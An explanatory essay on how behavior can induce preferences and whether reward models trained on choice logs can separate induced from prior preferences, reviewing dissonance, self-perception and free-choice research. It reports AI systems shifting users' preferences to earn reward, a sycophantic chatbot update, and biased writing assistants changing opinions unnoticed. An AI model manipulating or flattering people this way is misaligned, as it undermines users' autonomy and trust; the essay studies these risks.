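# How changed behavior changes preferences, and whether reward models can detect it

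## Prior preferences, induced preferences and reward models

A reward model is a statistical model that gives each option a score representing how much people prefer it. Engineers fit reward models to records of people's choices, and use the scores to train chatbots or to rank what a recommender system shows. The method treats choices as evidence of preferences that already existed. Psychologists and economists have long suspected that behavior also shapes preferences, and that people sometimes come to want to do something because they were first led to do it.

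Suppose a company runs an app through which office workers order drinks, and for a year the app has put coffee at the top of the screen and sold it at a discount. A reward model trained on every order from the app scores coffee well above tea. If the workers already preferred coffee before the app promoted it, the scores are a fair guide to what to offer them. If the promotion produced the preference, the scores partly reflect the company's own past policy, and a system that maximizes them will promote coffee even more. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, argue that current training methods run this risk because they assume that preferences are fixed, which lets a system earn reward by changing what people want.

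Preference here means a person's disposition to rank one option above another. Choices and ratings measure that disposition, with error.

### From choices to scores

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) recounts how the economist Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938 to define preference by choice and to drop mental states from the theory of the consumer. In the simplest version, coffee is at least as good as tea for a person if she picked coffee from some menu that also had tea on it. A revealed preference is thus one that an observer infers from what someone chooses, not from what she says. The observer must know the menu as well as the choice, since an order for coffee when the tea had run out is no evidence of how she ranks the two. Her choices must also be somewhat consistent. If she picks coffee from one menu that has both drinks, then takes tea and leaves the coffee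 when offered another menu with both, no single ranking fits the two choices.

Most economists did not fully accept Samuelson's view, and they still dispute what a preference is. Behaviorists hold that it is just a pattern of choices, while mentalists hold that it is a state of mind, which can cause choices and can exist without them. For a strict behaviorist, asking whether the workers in the coffee log wanted coffee before they ordered it only means asking whether their earlier choices followed the same pattern. A mentalist can add that their orders may have changed while their liking for coffee stayed the same. Anyone who describes a preference as a disposition that choices measure with error is taking the mentalist side, and most of the questions worth asking about the log depend on that view.

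Choices carry a good deal of information about later choices. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, had 267 people choose between lotteries 13 times, write instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them, and then make 13 new choices themselves. An agent given only the earlier choices predicted 74% of the later ones. An agent given only the written instructions predicted 71%, and two observed choices were enough to match that. But the experiment took 27 minutes on average, and it measured whether people go on choosing roughly as they chose before. A preference that an app created last spring would predict this autumn's orders just as well as one that a worker brought with her to the job, so the team can't use predictive accuracy to tell which of the two it has found.

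A reward model makes the same inference on a larger scale. The usual link between choices and scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 and which Lambert, in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a course lecture on training from human feedback, calls the backbone of reward modeling:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two options, and P(A over B) is the probability that a person offered both picks A. If coffee scores 1.5 and tea 0.5, the gap is 1 and the formula gives 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73. A gap of zero gives 0.5, and a gap of 2 gives 0.88. Adding ten to both scores changes none of the probabilities, because they depend only on the gap.

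Training uses the formula to infer scores from choices. For each recorded choice, it adjusts the scores to raise the probability they assign to the option the person picked. If workers who see both drinks order coffee 73 times in 100, the best-fitting score for coffee is about 1 higher than the score for the other drink. The formula does not include the date of a choice or what the person had been doing in the months before it.

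The choices come mainly from two places. One is annotators, usually paid, who compare two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. The other is user behavior, such as clicks on a recommender, or a thumbs-up, a heart or another message sent to a chat assistant. Large systems use both. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained the chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta fitted Bradley-Terry models to annotators' rankings, and separate models to predict whether a user would continue the conversation within ten minutes, react with a heart, or give a thumbs-up. The annotators' rankings supplied the main reward because the user signals stayed noisy even after heavy filtering. Of the user models, only those for continuing and for thumbs-up ended up helping to select training data. Other developers have relied on users more directly.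 *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes training a chatbot on a reward model's estimate of the chance of a heart reaction, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that an April 2025 update added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT as a reward signal, and that the company withdrew the update within days because the model had become too eager to please.

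Data from users is more exposed to the problem than data from annotators. An annotator usually compares responses she has never seen before, from a product she may not use. A user comes back, and her behavior in the tenth week may reflect changes caused by the first nine. Meta's team rebuilt part of its training data from the most recent user traffic at every update, so people who had been talking to one version supplied data for the next. The best version raised the depth of engagement by 19.4% over its baseline in a seven-day randomized test. Randomization shows that the new version caused the increase, but not whether it suited users' existing tastes better or had begun to shift them. Statisticians call this observational equivalence, because both explanations predict the same data and the data can't be used to tell them apart.

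### What counts as an induced preference

An induced preference is the part of a person's present preference that her behavior caused. The definition is a subtraction:

induced preference = present preference − the preference she would have now without the behavior

We can measure the preference of Mara, one of the office workers, as her score for coffee minus her score for tea. Before the app arrived, the gap was −2, and she would have picked coffee about 12% of the time. After a year of discounted coffee, it is +1, and she picks coffee 73% of the time. If her palate was changing anyway, and a year without any coffee would have left her at −1, or 27%, then the induced part is 1 − (−1) = 2. Simply comparing before and after gives 3, which attributes to the coffee a 1-point change that would have happened without it.

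In this example, "prior preference" can mean either the preference Mara had before the behavior (−2) or the one she would have had without it (−1). The two are equal only if her preference would have stayed the same without the behavior. Since they differ here, the subtraction should use the second value, −1.

Carroll, Foote and their co-authors use the same idea in their account of influence by AI systems. They write that anyone who says a system influenced someone has to answer the question "relative to what?" Their answer is how the person's evaluations would have developed if the system had done nothing. That baseline removes the system, whereas the subtraction above removes the behavior, and the two can give different results. Mara might have taken up coffee that year even without the app, because everyone on her new team drank it. Her coffee drinking would still have induced the preference,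 but the app would have made no difference to it. A team that wants to know what its product did to people needs the baseline without the product.

No one can observe the missing year under either baseline. As *Causal Inference for Recommendation* (2023) notes, the same item cannot be both recommended and not recommended. An estimate has to come from other people, other times, or a stand-in for the world without the system. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) used as their stand-in the preferences users would develop under a recommender that picks items at random. They ran the comparison on simulated users, whose preferences they could read directly. A recommender trained for long-run engagement scored higher than a short-sighted one (7.49 against 5.71) when judged by the preferences users ended up with, but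 lower (−1.09 against 2.01) when judged by the preferences users would have had under random recommendations. Engagement alone would therefore favor the recommender that did worse by the counterfactual measure. These scores illustrate the definition but don't show how large the effect is in real people, because the researchers gave the simulated users changeable preferences and designed the environment to reward changing them.

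### How motivation can follow behavior

A definition by subtraction doesn't specify what the behavior did to the person. Economists usually ask how to change behavior by changing motivation, for instance by paying people. In *Change Behavior, Motivation Will Follow(?)*, Chapman and Gneezy (2024) conclude that a change in behavior can change motivation, and they distinguish several ways this happens. Mara's coffee can illustrate all of them.

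In an example of preference discovery, Mara has never drunk coffee and assumes she would dislike it. The discount tempts her to try a cup, and she finds it delicious. Chapman and Gneezy hold that she already had a preference for coffee without knowing it, and that the cup revealed it. One try can be enough, but some discoveries require skill first. If Mara enjoys coffee only after learning to brew it properly, then on their view she has acquired the means of finding out what she likes.

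An acquired taste takes longer to form. Mara dislikes her first ten cups of coffee but keeps drinking it because her colleagues gather at the machine. By the fiftieth cup, she enjoys it. Chapman and Gneezy point to three psychological processes that could cause this change. People tend to like things more after repeated exposure (the mere-exposure effect). They also stop noticing an unpleasant feature such as bitterness (habituation), and they come to like a flavor that regularly precedes something pleasant, here the lift from caffeine (conditioning). Once the taste has formed, Mara enjoys coffee for itself, even without her colleagues around.

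In acquired instrumental behavior, the coffee drinker still finds coffee bitter but has learned that it gets her alertness or company. She already wanted both and has found a new way to get them. Chapman and Gneezy suggest asking whether she would happily drink good decaf alone, and they generalize the question into a thought experiment about a magic button that delivers the outcome without the activity.

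Psychologists and economists define habit differently. Psychologists mean a link between a cue and an act. When Mara reaches her desk at nine, she walks to the coffee machine, even if she has slept well and doesn't need caffeine. Economists call a behavior a habit when having done it before makes it easier or more rewarding now. Coffee is easier for Mara to get because she owns a mug, knows which button to press, and knows when the queue is short. She can have either kind of habit without liking coffee any more than she did before.

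| Case | What the earlier cups changed | Does taste change? | What to expect if the office switches to good decaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference discovery | Her knowledge of what she likes | No | She keeps drinking it |
| Acquired taste | How much she enjoys coffee itself | Yes | She keeps drinking it |
| Acquired instrumental behavior | Her knowledge of what coffee does for her | No | She stops, if caffeine was the point |
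| Habit, in psychology | The pull of a cue | Not necessarily | She carries on while the routine lasts |
| Habit, in economics | The cost or reward of the next cup | Not necessarily | She carries on while it stays easy |

Only acquired taste clearly involves a change in taste, and it is hard to separate from habit. Chapman and Gneezy first describe habit as a change in motivation that need not involve a change in preference, but their conclusion lists it among the cases that yield "a newly revealed or newly formed preference". They cite Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy's economic model of habit, in which past consumption can raise the benefit of the next unit. If a drink brings more pleasure because of earlier ones, the effect is hard to distinguish from an acquired taste. The paper also offers a classification but no measurements, and it leaves open whether an outside incentive can produce a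 taste in someone who has not decided to change.

The classification does not fully match the subtraction. Discovery counts as an induced preference because Mara would still rank tea above coffee without the first cup, even though her underlying taste never changed. With habit, her past orders may make her next order more likely, which economists call state dependence, without changing how she ranks the two drinks. So showing that behavior caused a pattern of choices does not show that it changed anyone's taste. The distinction matters for what a team does next, because few people would want an app to unlearn something they were glad to discover. But every row of the table can appear in an order log as the same rising count of coffees.

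Some economists doubt that any cases belong in the acquired-taste row. George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that stable preferences, together with changes in information, prices and income, can explain addiction, fashion and the effects of advertising. Their view easily accommodates discovery, instrumental behavior and habits that only make an act easier, but it fits acquired taste badly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives several reasons to think that tastes do change: appetites vary with blood sugar, hormones and age, most people remember liking things they no longer like, and self-restraint makes little sense for someone whose desires are fixed. Psychologists also explain how an act can change an attitude, chiefly through cognitive dissonance and self-perception.

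### Explanations that need no effect of behavior

The earlier cups may also have had no effect on preference. A log can show people repeating their choices, or choosing coffee over tea more often as time passes, even if their behavior never changed their preferences.

The simplest alternative is that people have stable tastes. Suppose half the workers choose coffee on 90% of days and the other half on 10%, and yesterday's drink has no effect on today's. Of the people who had coffee yesterday, 82% will have it today, compared with 18% of those who had tea. Yesterday's order predicts today's only because it indicates which half a person probably belongs to. Economists call such lasting differences between people heterogeneity, and in a log of repeated choices they are easy to mistake for an effect of earlier choices.

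Measurement noise can look like a change in preference. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for cases in which an annotator had rated nearly the same thing twice. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the training method that turns such ratings into a reward.) In one public dataset, PRISM, the two scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale in 136 of 683 pairs. One person rated an identical exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Someone who saw only the 10 and then the 100 might conclude that the annotator's preference had changed. In a second dataset, PluriHarms, the share was higher, 240 of 673, but the researchers had to match prompts more loosely there, and some of the disagreement reflects real differences between the prompts. Selecting people by their ratings makes the error worse.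 If the app offers its discount to workers who gave coffee a low rating, some of them will have rated it low by accident, and their next ratings will rise on average whether or not they drink any.

Noise does not always average out. In PluriHarms, the less consistent annotators also rated content as less harmful, by about 13 points, and removing them reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that some ratings express no preference and that people form others on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. Similarly, Wu (2026) found in *Aligning to Illusions* that annotators failed to notice 91% of the cases where the experimenter secretly swapped their chosen response for the one they had rejected. For the team with the log, this means there may have been no settled preference to classify as prior or induced.

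Tastes also drift by themselves. Mara's palate was moving from −2 to −1 without any coffee, and a whole office's tastes can shift together with the seasons or with a fashion unrelated to the app. Lambert notes that annotators' preferences drift too, both while they label and afterward. Drift is a problem because it has a direction, unlike noise, and because it tends to coincide with the launch of whatever the team is studying. Only a comparison with people or periods that the app did not affect can separate drift from the app's effect.

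These explanations can all be true at once, alongside a real effect. Mara may have already leaned toward coffee, rated it carelessly, drifted a little in her preferences, and acquired some of the taste at work. The practical task is to estimate how much of the gap between coffee and tea each could explain.

### The order of work

Before looking at its own data, the team should review the experiments on how far acting, choosing and repeating can change a preference. If those effects are usually small, a year of discounts is unlikely to have produced a large gap on its own, and stable taste becomes the default explanation. The team should then examine how the reward model was fitted, because that determines whether any trace of the steering remains in the model's scores or only in the raw log. After that, it can consider three tests. The first uses the order of each person's repeated choices,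 the second checks whether purchases fit a single set of preferences, and the third assigns the influence at random and later withdraws it. The tests need different data and rule out different explanations, so the choice among them depends on what the team recorded and whether it can still run an experiment. The team should decide how to respond last, because whether to keep a learned preference, give it less weight or ask people again depends on which explanation remains and how strongly the evidence supports it.

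## What changes when people act against their attitudes

A worker who dislikes coffee but orders it because the app has made it cheap is acting against her attitude. Psychologists use "attitude" for how favorably a person evaluates something, and they usually measure it with a rating. Unlike a preference, an attitude can concern a single thing. Since the 1950s, psychologists have run many experiments in which people argue for a position they disagree with and then rate it. Their ratings often move toward the position they argued for. Two theories, cognitive dissonance and self-perception, explain this shift differently, and both are relevant to whether a year of discounted coffee could have made anyone like coffee.

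### Dissonance and self-perception

Leon Festinger published the theory of cognitive dissonance in 1957. Festinger and Carlsmith (1959), in *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance*, apply it to a person who privately believes one thing and publicly states the opposite. Her knowledge of what she believes clashes with her knowledge of what she said, and the clash is unpleasant. Any good reason she had for saying it, such as a payment or a threat, fits with the statement and makes the clash less severe. Festinger and Carlsmith treat the total dissonance as a function of

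D / (D + C)

where D is the sum of the elements that clash with the statement and C the sum of those that support it. Suppose the clash has a weight of 4. If a small payment has a weight of 1, the ratio is 4/5, or 0.8. If a large payment has a weight of 12, it is 4/16, or 0.25. The speaker can't unsay the statement, but she can reduce the dissonance by moving her private opinion toward it. The theory therefore predicts that a smaller reward will change her opinion more, provided it is just large enough to get her to speak.

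To test this, Festinger and Carlsmith gave 71 male students at Stanford an hour of tedious work. Each spent half an hour repeatedly filling a tray with 12 spools and emptying it, and another half hour turning 48 pegs a quarter turn at a time. The experimenter then told some of the students that an assistant had failed to turn up, and offered them $1 or $20 to tell the next participant that the tasks were fun. That participant was actually a student the researchers had hired. A control group did the tasks but did not talk to the next participant. An interviewer who did not know which group a student was in then asked him to rate how enjoyable the tasks had been, from −5 to +5.

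The control group averaged −0.45, students who had received $20 averaged −0.05, and those who had received $1 averaged +1.35. The $1 group differed from both other groups by more than chance would easily explain. Students in the $1 group also said they were more willing to take part in a similar experiment (+1.20, against −0.25 for the $20 group and −0.62 for the controls), but those differences were less certain.

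Each average comes from only 20 students, after the researchers excluded 11 others. Some had become suspicious, some had refused the money, and two had told the woman that the tasks were really boring. Seven of the 11 came from the $1 group. Students who refuse to praise a dull task are probably the least likely to persuade themselves that they enjoyed it, so excluding them may have raised the $1 average.

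Daryl Bem proposed a rival account, self-perception theory, in 1967 and set it out more fully in 1972. He argued that people often lack direct knowledge of their own attitudes, and that when their feelings are weak or ambiguous, they infer their attitudes as an outsider would, from their behavior and its circumstances. An observer who hears a student praise peg-turning for $1 may conclude that he rather liked it, because $1 seems too little to explain the praise. If the student was paid $20, the observer will attribute the praise to the money. A student who reasons about himself this way will give the ratings that Festinger and Carlsmith found, without feeling any tension.

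On both theories, an obvious outside reason for an act weakens its effect on attitude. If Mara buys coffee at half price, she can explain her order by the discount, so neither theory gives much reason to expect her to like coffee more. If coffee is at the top of the screen instead, she may not notice that the placement influenced her and may regard the order as entirely her own choice. So if these theories are right, the placement is more likely than the discount to have changed what the office workers like.

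### Attempts to separate the two theories

Bem's account implies that an observer can guess a person's attitude after the act about as well as the person can report it. Calder, Ross and Insko (1973), in *Attitude change and attitude attribution*, paired each participant with an observer who watched him do a dull task and then make insincere remarks about it. The observers' guesses closely followed the participants' own ratings. But the observers guessed that people who had chosen freely enjoyed the task least, whereas Bem's theory implies that they should take a free choice as a sign of liking.

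Other researchers tested whether discomfort drives the change. If it does, people who blame their discomfort on something else should have no need to change their minds. *Dissonance and the pill* (Zanna and Cooper, 1974) gave 77 male students a pill and then had them write essays against their own views. Some students could easily decline to write the essay and others could not. Among those who expected no side effects from the pill, free choice produced more attitude change, as dissonance theory predicts. This effect nearly vanished among students who thought the pill would make them tense, and it grew among those who thought it would relax them. Self-perception theory has no obvious explanation for this, since a belief about a pill does not change what an observer would infer from the essay.

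Joel Cooper, Mark Zanna and Peter Taves tested real drugs in 1978, but told every participant that the pill was a placebo. An amphetamine increased attitude change in people who had chosen freely to write, and a sedative reduced it. The amphetamine also produced attitude change in people who had little choice. This suggests that bodily arousal from any source contributes to attitude change.

Croyle and Cooper (1983), in *Dissonance Arousal*, tried to measure the arousal while students wrote essays. They recorded brief changes in skin conductance, which become more frequent with arousal. Students who freely wrote against their own views averaged 8.1 of these responses, compared with 4.6 among those who freely wrote in favor of their views and 5.5 among those with little choice. But the students with the most arousal did not change their attitudes. Croyle and Cooper suggested that these students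 had blamed the recording equipment for how they felt. That is possible, but it means the theory can explain both a change in attitude and no change. Losch and Cacioppo (1990), in *Cognitive dissonance may enhance sympathetic tonus*, later concluded that people change their attitudes to relieve unpleasant feelings, not to reduce arousal itself.

Fazio, Zanna and Cooper (1977), in *Dissonance and self-perception*, proposed that self-perception explains attitude change when someone endorses a position close enough to her own view that she finds it acceptable (within her latitude of acceptance), and that dissonance explains it when she endorses a more distant position that she rejects (within her latitude of rejection). In their experiment, some participants could blame any tension they felt on an outside source. Among these participants, those who had endorsed an acceptable position changed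 their attitudes relative to people given little choice, but those who had endorsed a position they rejected did not.

On that account, a worker who mildly likes coffee could infer from her orders that she likes it a lot, while a worker who detests it would first have to feel uncomfortable about ordering it. But all this evidence comes from small groups, and most of it relies on the difference between free and constrained choice. Zanna and Cooper's 77 students were split across six conditions, about 13 in each.

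### When a reward lowers liking

Unlike dissonance theory, self-perception theory also predicts that rewarding people for an activity they already enjoy can make them less interested in it once the reward stops, because they may conclude that they were doing it for the reward. Psychologists call this the overjustification effect.

Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett tested the idea in 1973 with preschool children who already liked drawing. Some children agreed to draw in order to get an award, others got the award as a surprise afterward, and the rest got nothing. The children who had drawn for the award later showed less interest in drawing than the other two groups. Since the surprise group got the same award and kept their interest, the loss of interest came from having the award as a reason to draw. Edward Deci had already reported in 1971 that payment could reduce college students'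 interest in an activity they enjoyed. Dissonance is an unlikely explanation for either result, because people doing something they already like have nothing to feel uncomfortable about.

In the coffee log, the effect would make a preference look stronger while it was getting weaker. Suppose a worker liked coffee before the app arrived. The discount leads her to buy more, and she comes to think she drinks coffee because it is cheap. Her induced preference is negative, even though her orders have risen. They will fall below their old level only when the discount ends. The comparison with the children is loose, because the app lowers the price of coffee and doesn't ask anyone to drink it to earn a prize. Still, the team can't assume that a promotion can only increase liking.

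### A replication in 39 laboratories

The standard test of dissonance theory is the induced-compliance experiment, in which researchers get people to act against an attitude while varying how free they feel to refuse. Croyle and Cooper ran a typical one with 30 male Princeton students who opposed a ban on alcohol on campus. Ten wrote arguments for the ban after being told they could decline, ten were instructed to write for it, and ten freely wrote against it. On a 31-point scale, the students who chose to write for the ban moved 7.2 points toward the position in their essays, compared with 2.5 points for those instructed to write for it and 2.4 points for those who wrote against it.

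Psychologists often express such differences as Cohen's d, the gap between two group averages divided by the typical spread of scores within a group. Croyle and Cooper's result comes to d = 2.40. If scores follow a bell curve, a gap that large puts the average member of the high-choice group above about 99% of the comparison group. Few effects in social psychology are nearly this large, and a typical one is about 0.43. The average effect in induced-compliance experiments was 0.81 in one meta-analysis and 0.51 in a later one.

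Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, repeated the experiment with 4,898 students in 39 laboratories across 19 countries. Reviewers had approved the design and the main analyses before any data were collected. In nearly all the laboratories, students had five minutes to write arguments for raising tuition fees, which most of them opposed. Students in the high-choice group were told that taking part was completely voluntary, and they consented. Those in the low-choice group were simply told to begin. A third group freely wrote about other policies that a university committee might examine. Most laboratories had also asked students for their views on tuition at least a week earlier.

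| Measure (9-point scale) | For higher fees, high choice | For higher fees, low choice | Neutral essay, high choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt free to decline | 6.50 | 4.44 | 6.91 |
| Support for higher fees after the essay | 2.60 | 2.66 | 2.14 |
| Change since the earlier survey | +1.00 | +0.97 | +0.47 |

The instructions substantially changed how free students felt (d = 0.77), but had no detectable effect on their attitudes. The effect of high versus low choice on attitudes after the essay was d = −0.03 (95% confidence interval −0.10 to 0.04), and the effect on attitude change was 0.017. Within the high-choice group, students who argued for higher fees ended up more favorable to them than students who wrote a neutral essay (d = 0.26), and their attitudes had changed more (d = 0.31). The results stayed much the same when the researchers left out students who had refused to write or had ignored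 the instructions, and the effects did not differ significantly between laboratories.

In the bottom row, students who argued for higher fees raised their ratings by 1.00 point, but those who wrote on other topics also raised theirs by 0.47, so arguing for the increase accounts for only about 0.53 of a point. The first ratings averaged 1.6 on a scale that starts at 1, so they had far more room to rise than to fall. After arguing for higher fees, students still rated them at 2.60 on average, well below the midpoint of 5, so the essay did not reverse the typical student's opinion.

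We can roughly translate this effect to the coffee log by supposing that the gaps between workers' scores for coffee and tea have a standard deviation of 1.5. An effect of 0.31 standard deviations would then shift a person's gap toward coffee by about 0.47. Mara's gap would have been −1 without the coffee, so the shift would bring it to about −0.53 and raise her chance of picking coffee from 27% to 37%. The induced part of her preference was 2, over four times what one essay would produce. A year of orders might have a larger effect than a five-minute essay because of repetition, but the essay result gives no reason to think that acting against an attitude will turn a clear preference for tea into a clear preference for coffee.

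### What the result does to dissonance theory

The replication is mainly evidence against the version of the theory in which people change their attitudes because they feel responsible for a free choice. It is also a problem for Bem's self-perception theory, which predicts a larger shift under high choice too, because an outsider should learn more about someone's views from an essay she chose to write than from one she was told to write.

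Vaidis and colleagues consider whether the remaining effect supports an older reading of Festinger, in which inconsistency alone is enough to cause dissonance. Students who argued for higher fees reported feeling more conflicted (d = 0.58) and more uncomfortable (d = 0.22) than those who wrote the neutral essay. But among those who had freely argued for higher fees, the more uncomfortable students ended up less favorable to the increase, the opposite of what one might expect if discomfort pushes people to change their minds. This result is hard to interpret because the students reported their feelings after giving their attitudes, and those who had changed their minds may already have felt better.

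Self-persuasion is a simpler explanation. Students who spend five minutes thinking of reasons to raise tuition may find some of them convincing. This requires neither discomfort nor a sense of free choice, and it fits the finding that both groups who argued for higher tuition moved equally. Festinger and Carlsmith had considered a similar explanation for their own result. They had raters score tapes of the students' conversations with the woman and found that the $1 group had not argued more persuasively than the $20 group. That evidence counts against self-persuasion as the cause of the difference between $1 and $20, but it does not show that self-persuasion had no effect in the later experiment. Comparison with the neutral essay doesn't show whether it had an effect either, because students who wrote that essay did not spend the time thinking about the case for higher tuition.

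Three published commentaries disputed what to conclude from the replication, and the replication team responded in *When Replication Fails* (Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2024). Eddie Harmon-Jones and Cindy Harmon-Jones pointed out that the low-choice students rated their freedom near the middle of the scale, so they too may have felt free enough to experience dissonance. In that case, the two groups should not differ. Sleegers and colleagues replied that the low-choice groups behind nine earlier results had felt even freer, yet researchers had interpreted those results as supporting the theory. The Harmon-Joneses also suggested that a short filler task before the essay could have weakened the effect. Sleegers and colleagues answered that people are almost always doing something beforehand, so an effect this fragile would rarely appear in ordinary life.

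Pauer, Linne and Erb reanalyzed the data and found that students who felt freer also changed their attitudes more after arguing for higher fees. Dissonance theory predicts this, but nobody randomly assigned how free students felt, so students with strong views against higher fees may have both felt less free and changed their minds less. Cyrus-Lai, Tierney and Uhlmann were more willing to accept the failure to replicate. They noted that when large projects fail to reproduce an effect, results usually vary little between sites, and the researchers' eminence does not predict success.

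The earlier literature is too weak to outweigh the new result. Sleegers and colleagues examined 104 induced-compliance studies that used essays and found a median of 13.5 people per condition. None of the earlier studies was preregistered. With groups that small, a difference is significant on a conventional test only if d is at least about 0.8. If journals mostly published significant results, the average published effect would be near 0.8 even if the true effect were much smaller. The earlier meta-analysis found an average of 0.81. Sleegers and colleagues do not claim to have disproved dissonance theory, since they tested only one of the experiments that support it. Festinger's theory also covers choices between attractive options, for example, which psychologists study with a different design.

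Evidence from outside the laboratory is also discouraging for the theory, though some of it tests the theory only loosely. *Cults, Conscripts, and College Boys*, a commentary written after the replication, draws on quasi-experimental studies of military conscription, studies that followed fraternity members over time, and archival work on religious groups whose prophecies failed. Forced or effortful participation did not lead people to justify it as the theory would suggest. Harsher hazing did not predict greater solidarity in fraternities, and cults tended not to survive failed prophecies. However, conscripts are a poor test of the version of the theory that requires free choice, because being forced to serve already explains why they did. Their experience is stronger evidence against the broader idea that people come to approve of whatever they are made to do.

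### Writing with an opinionated assistant

The effect that survived the replication came from writing arguments, and people now often write with an AI system that suggests the words. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes an experiment by Maurice Jakesch in which more than 1,500 people wrote a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. Some used an assistant that favored one side. They were twice as likely as people writing without AI to write a paragraph that agreed with the assistant, and significantly more likely to say afterward that they held that opinion. The researchers found the same influence on a second topic, according to Technology Networks' *Using AI Can Shift Your Opinion*, but did not yet know how long it lasted.

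In a later, larger study from the same research group, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, Williams-Ceci, Naaman and colleagues (2026) ran two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people. Participants wrote about public issues, including the death penalty, standardized testing and voting by people with felony convictions, while an assistant offered biased autocomplete suggestions. A survey after the task found that their attitudes had moved toward the assistant's position. Particle.news reports in *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* that the shift was about half a point on a five-point scale, and that most participants noticed neither the bias nor the change in their own views.

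Half a point is an eighth of that scale's range, while the 0.53-point shift from arguing for higher tuition was about a fifteenth of the range of its nine-point scale. The comparison is rough, since the topics differ and opposition to higher fees was so strong to begin with, but it suggests that an assistant's suggestions can have at least as much effect as a psychologist's instructions. It does not show that the effect lasts, because a survey after the task measures what people think once they have finished writing, not whether the new preference still shapes their choices a month later.

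Researchers also want to know whether people changed their minds because they wrote the arguments or only because they saw them. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that the suggestions moved opinions more than pre-written arguments did, so reading a case for one side does not seem to explain the whole shift. The researchers' explanation is that users in effect write the biased views themselves, which is close to self-persuasion. But according to Particle.news, attitudes also moved among people who did not accept the suggested text, who can't have been persuaded by adopting the assistant's words as their own.

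Both findings could be true if suggestions influence people while they are deciding what to say. Someone who rejects a suggestion that supports the death penalty still has to consider it, and may write a milder version in her own words. People also chose whether to accept the suggestions, so those who did and those who didn't may have differed from the start. A cleaner test would randomly assign some people to write with the suggestions and others to read the same suggestions, one at a time and at the same pace, without writing. If the writers' attitudes changed more, authorship would be the likely reason.

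Warnings about the bias did not prevent the shift, whether people saw them before or after writing. Telling users that a writing assistant is slanted may therefore not be enough to recover the opinions they held before they used it. A company that collects ratings from these users would need to record their opinions first, or compare them with people who wrote without the assistant.

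## What making a choice does to liking

Few of the office workers ever wrote an argument for coffee, but they picked it over tea several times a week. Festinger's theory also covers this case. A worker who takes the coffee gives up whatever she liked about tea, and she can ease the conflict by liking coffee more and tea less. Self-perception theory predicts the same shift. If either theory is right, each order strengthens the preference behind it, and part of the preference that a year's log of orders shows comes from the ordering itself.

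### Brehm's free-choice experiment

In 1956 the psychologist Jack Brehm had people rate a set of household goods, choose one of two to keep, and then rate the whole set again. Psychologists call this the free-choice experiment, and they summarize the result with a number called the spread:

spread = change in the chosen item's rating − change in the rejected item's rating

If a worker rates coffee and tea 7 each, picks coffee, and later rates coffee 8 and tea 6, the spread is coffee's change minus tea's, or 1 − (−1) = 2. Psychologists call a positive average spread "spreading of alternatives", and for decades they took it as evidence that choosing changes what people like.

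Researchers found this spreading repeatedly over the next fifty years. *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm* (Izuma and Murayama, 2013) cites a meta-analysis of 18 studies with an average effect of d = 0.61 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 0.66). Researchers also reported spreading in patients with amnesia, and a related effect in four-year-old children and capuchin monkeys. If patients who forget a choice still adjust their liking to fit it, the adjustment can't depend on remembering the choice. Nor can it depend on a developed sense of self if monkeys do it too.

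### A choice also reveals a preference

In *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010), Chen and Risen argued that ratings would spread in Brehm's experiment even if choosing had no effect. They assume that ratings reflect people's preferences on average but contain some error, and that people choose what they prefer more often than not. Hardly anyone would dispute these assumptions.

Suppose a worker rates coffee and tea 7 each, but her true liking is 7.5 for coffee and 6.5 for tea. She picks coffee 80% of the time. Her preferences never change, so her second ratings average 7.5 for coffee and 6.5 for tea whichever drink she picks.

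| Her choice | Probability | Chosen drink | Rejected drink | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | 0.8 | 7 to 7.5 | 7 to 6.5 | +1 |
| Tea | 0.2 | 7 to 6.5 | 7 to 7.5 | −1 |

The expected spread is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. It arises because the person already liked one drink more than the other, though the first ratings didn't show it. The choice and the second ratings both reflect that difference, so they tend to agree. A researcher who sees only the ratings will wrongly conclude that choosing caused the 0.6-point spread.

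The error comes from letting the worker's own choice decide which drink to label "chosen". Chen and Risen call this "a subtle form of non-random assignment". If the researcher had tossed a coin to label the drinks, +1 and −1 would have been equally common, and the average would have been zero.

Adding the usual control group did not solve the problem. Controls rated everything twice without choosing, and sometimes received one of the items as a gift. Nobody knew which item they would have chosen, so researchers compared how much the initially higher-rated item's lead over the other item grew in each group. They first excluded anyone in the choice group who had picked the lower-rated item, about 25% of participants on average. Their first ratings were the most likely to be wrong, but similar people stayed in the control group.

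The experiment with children and monkeys had a similar flaw. Egan, Santos and Bloom (2007) found three stickers that a child seemed to like equally, let her choose between A and B, and then offered her the rejected B against C. Children took B only 37% of the time, compared with 53% when they had received A without choosing it. The researchers concluded that rejecting B had made the children like it less. Chen and Risen reply that children whose tastes never changed would take B about a third of the time, close to the 37% observed, rather than half the time. Three stickers can be ranked in six orders, and a child who picks A over B probably has one of three: ABC, ACB or CAB. B ranks above C in only one of these.

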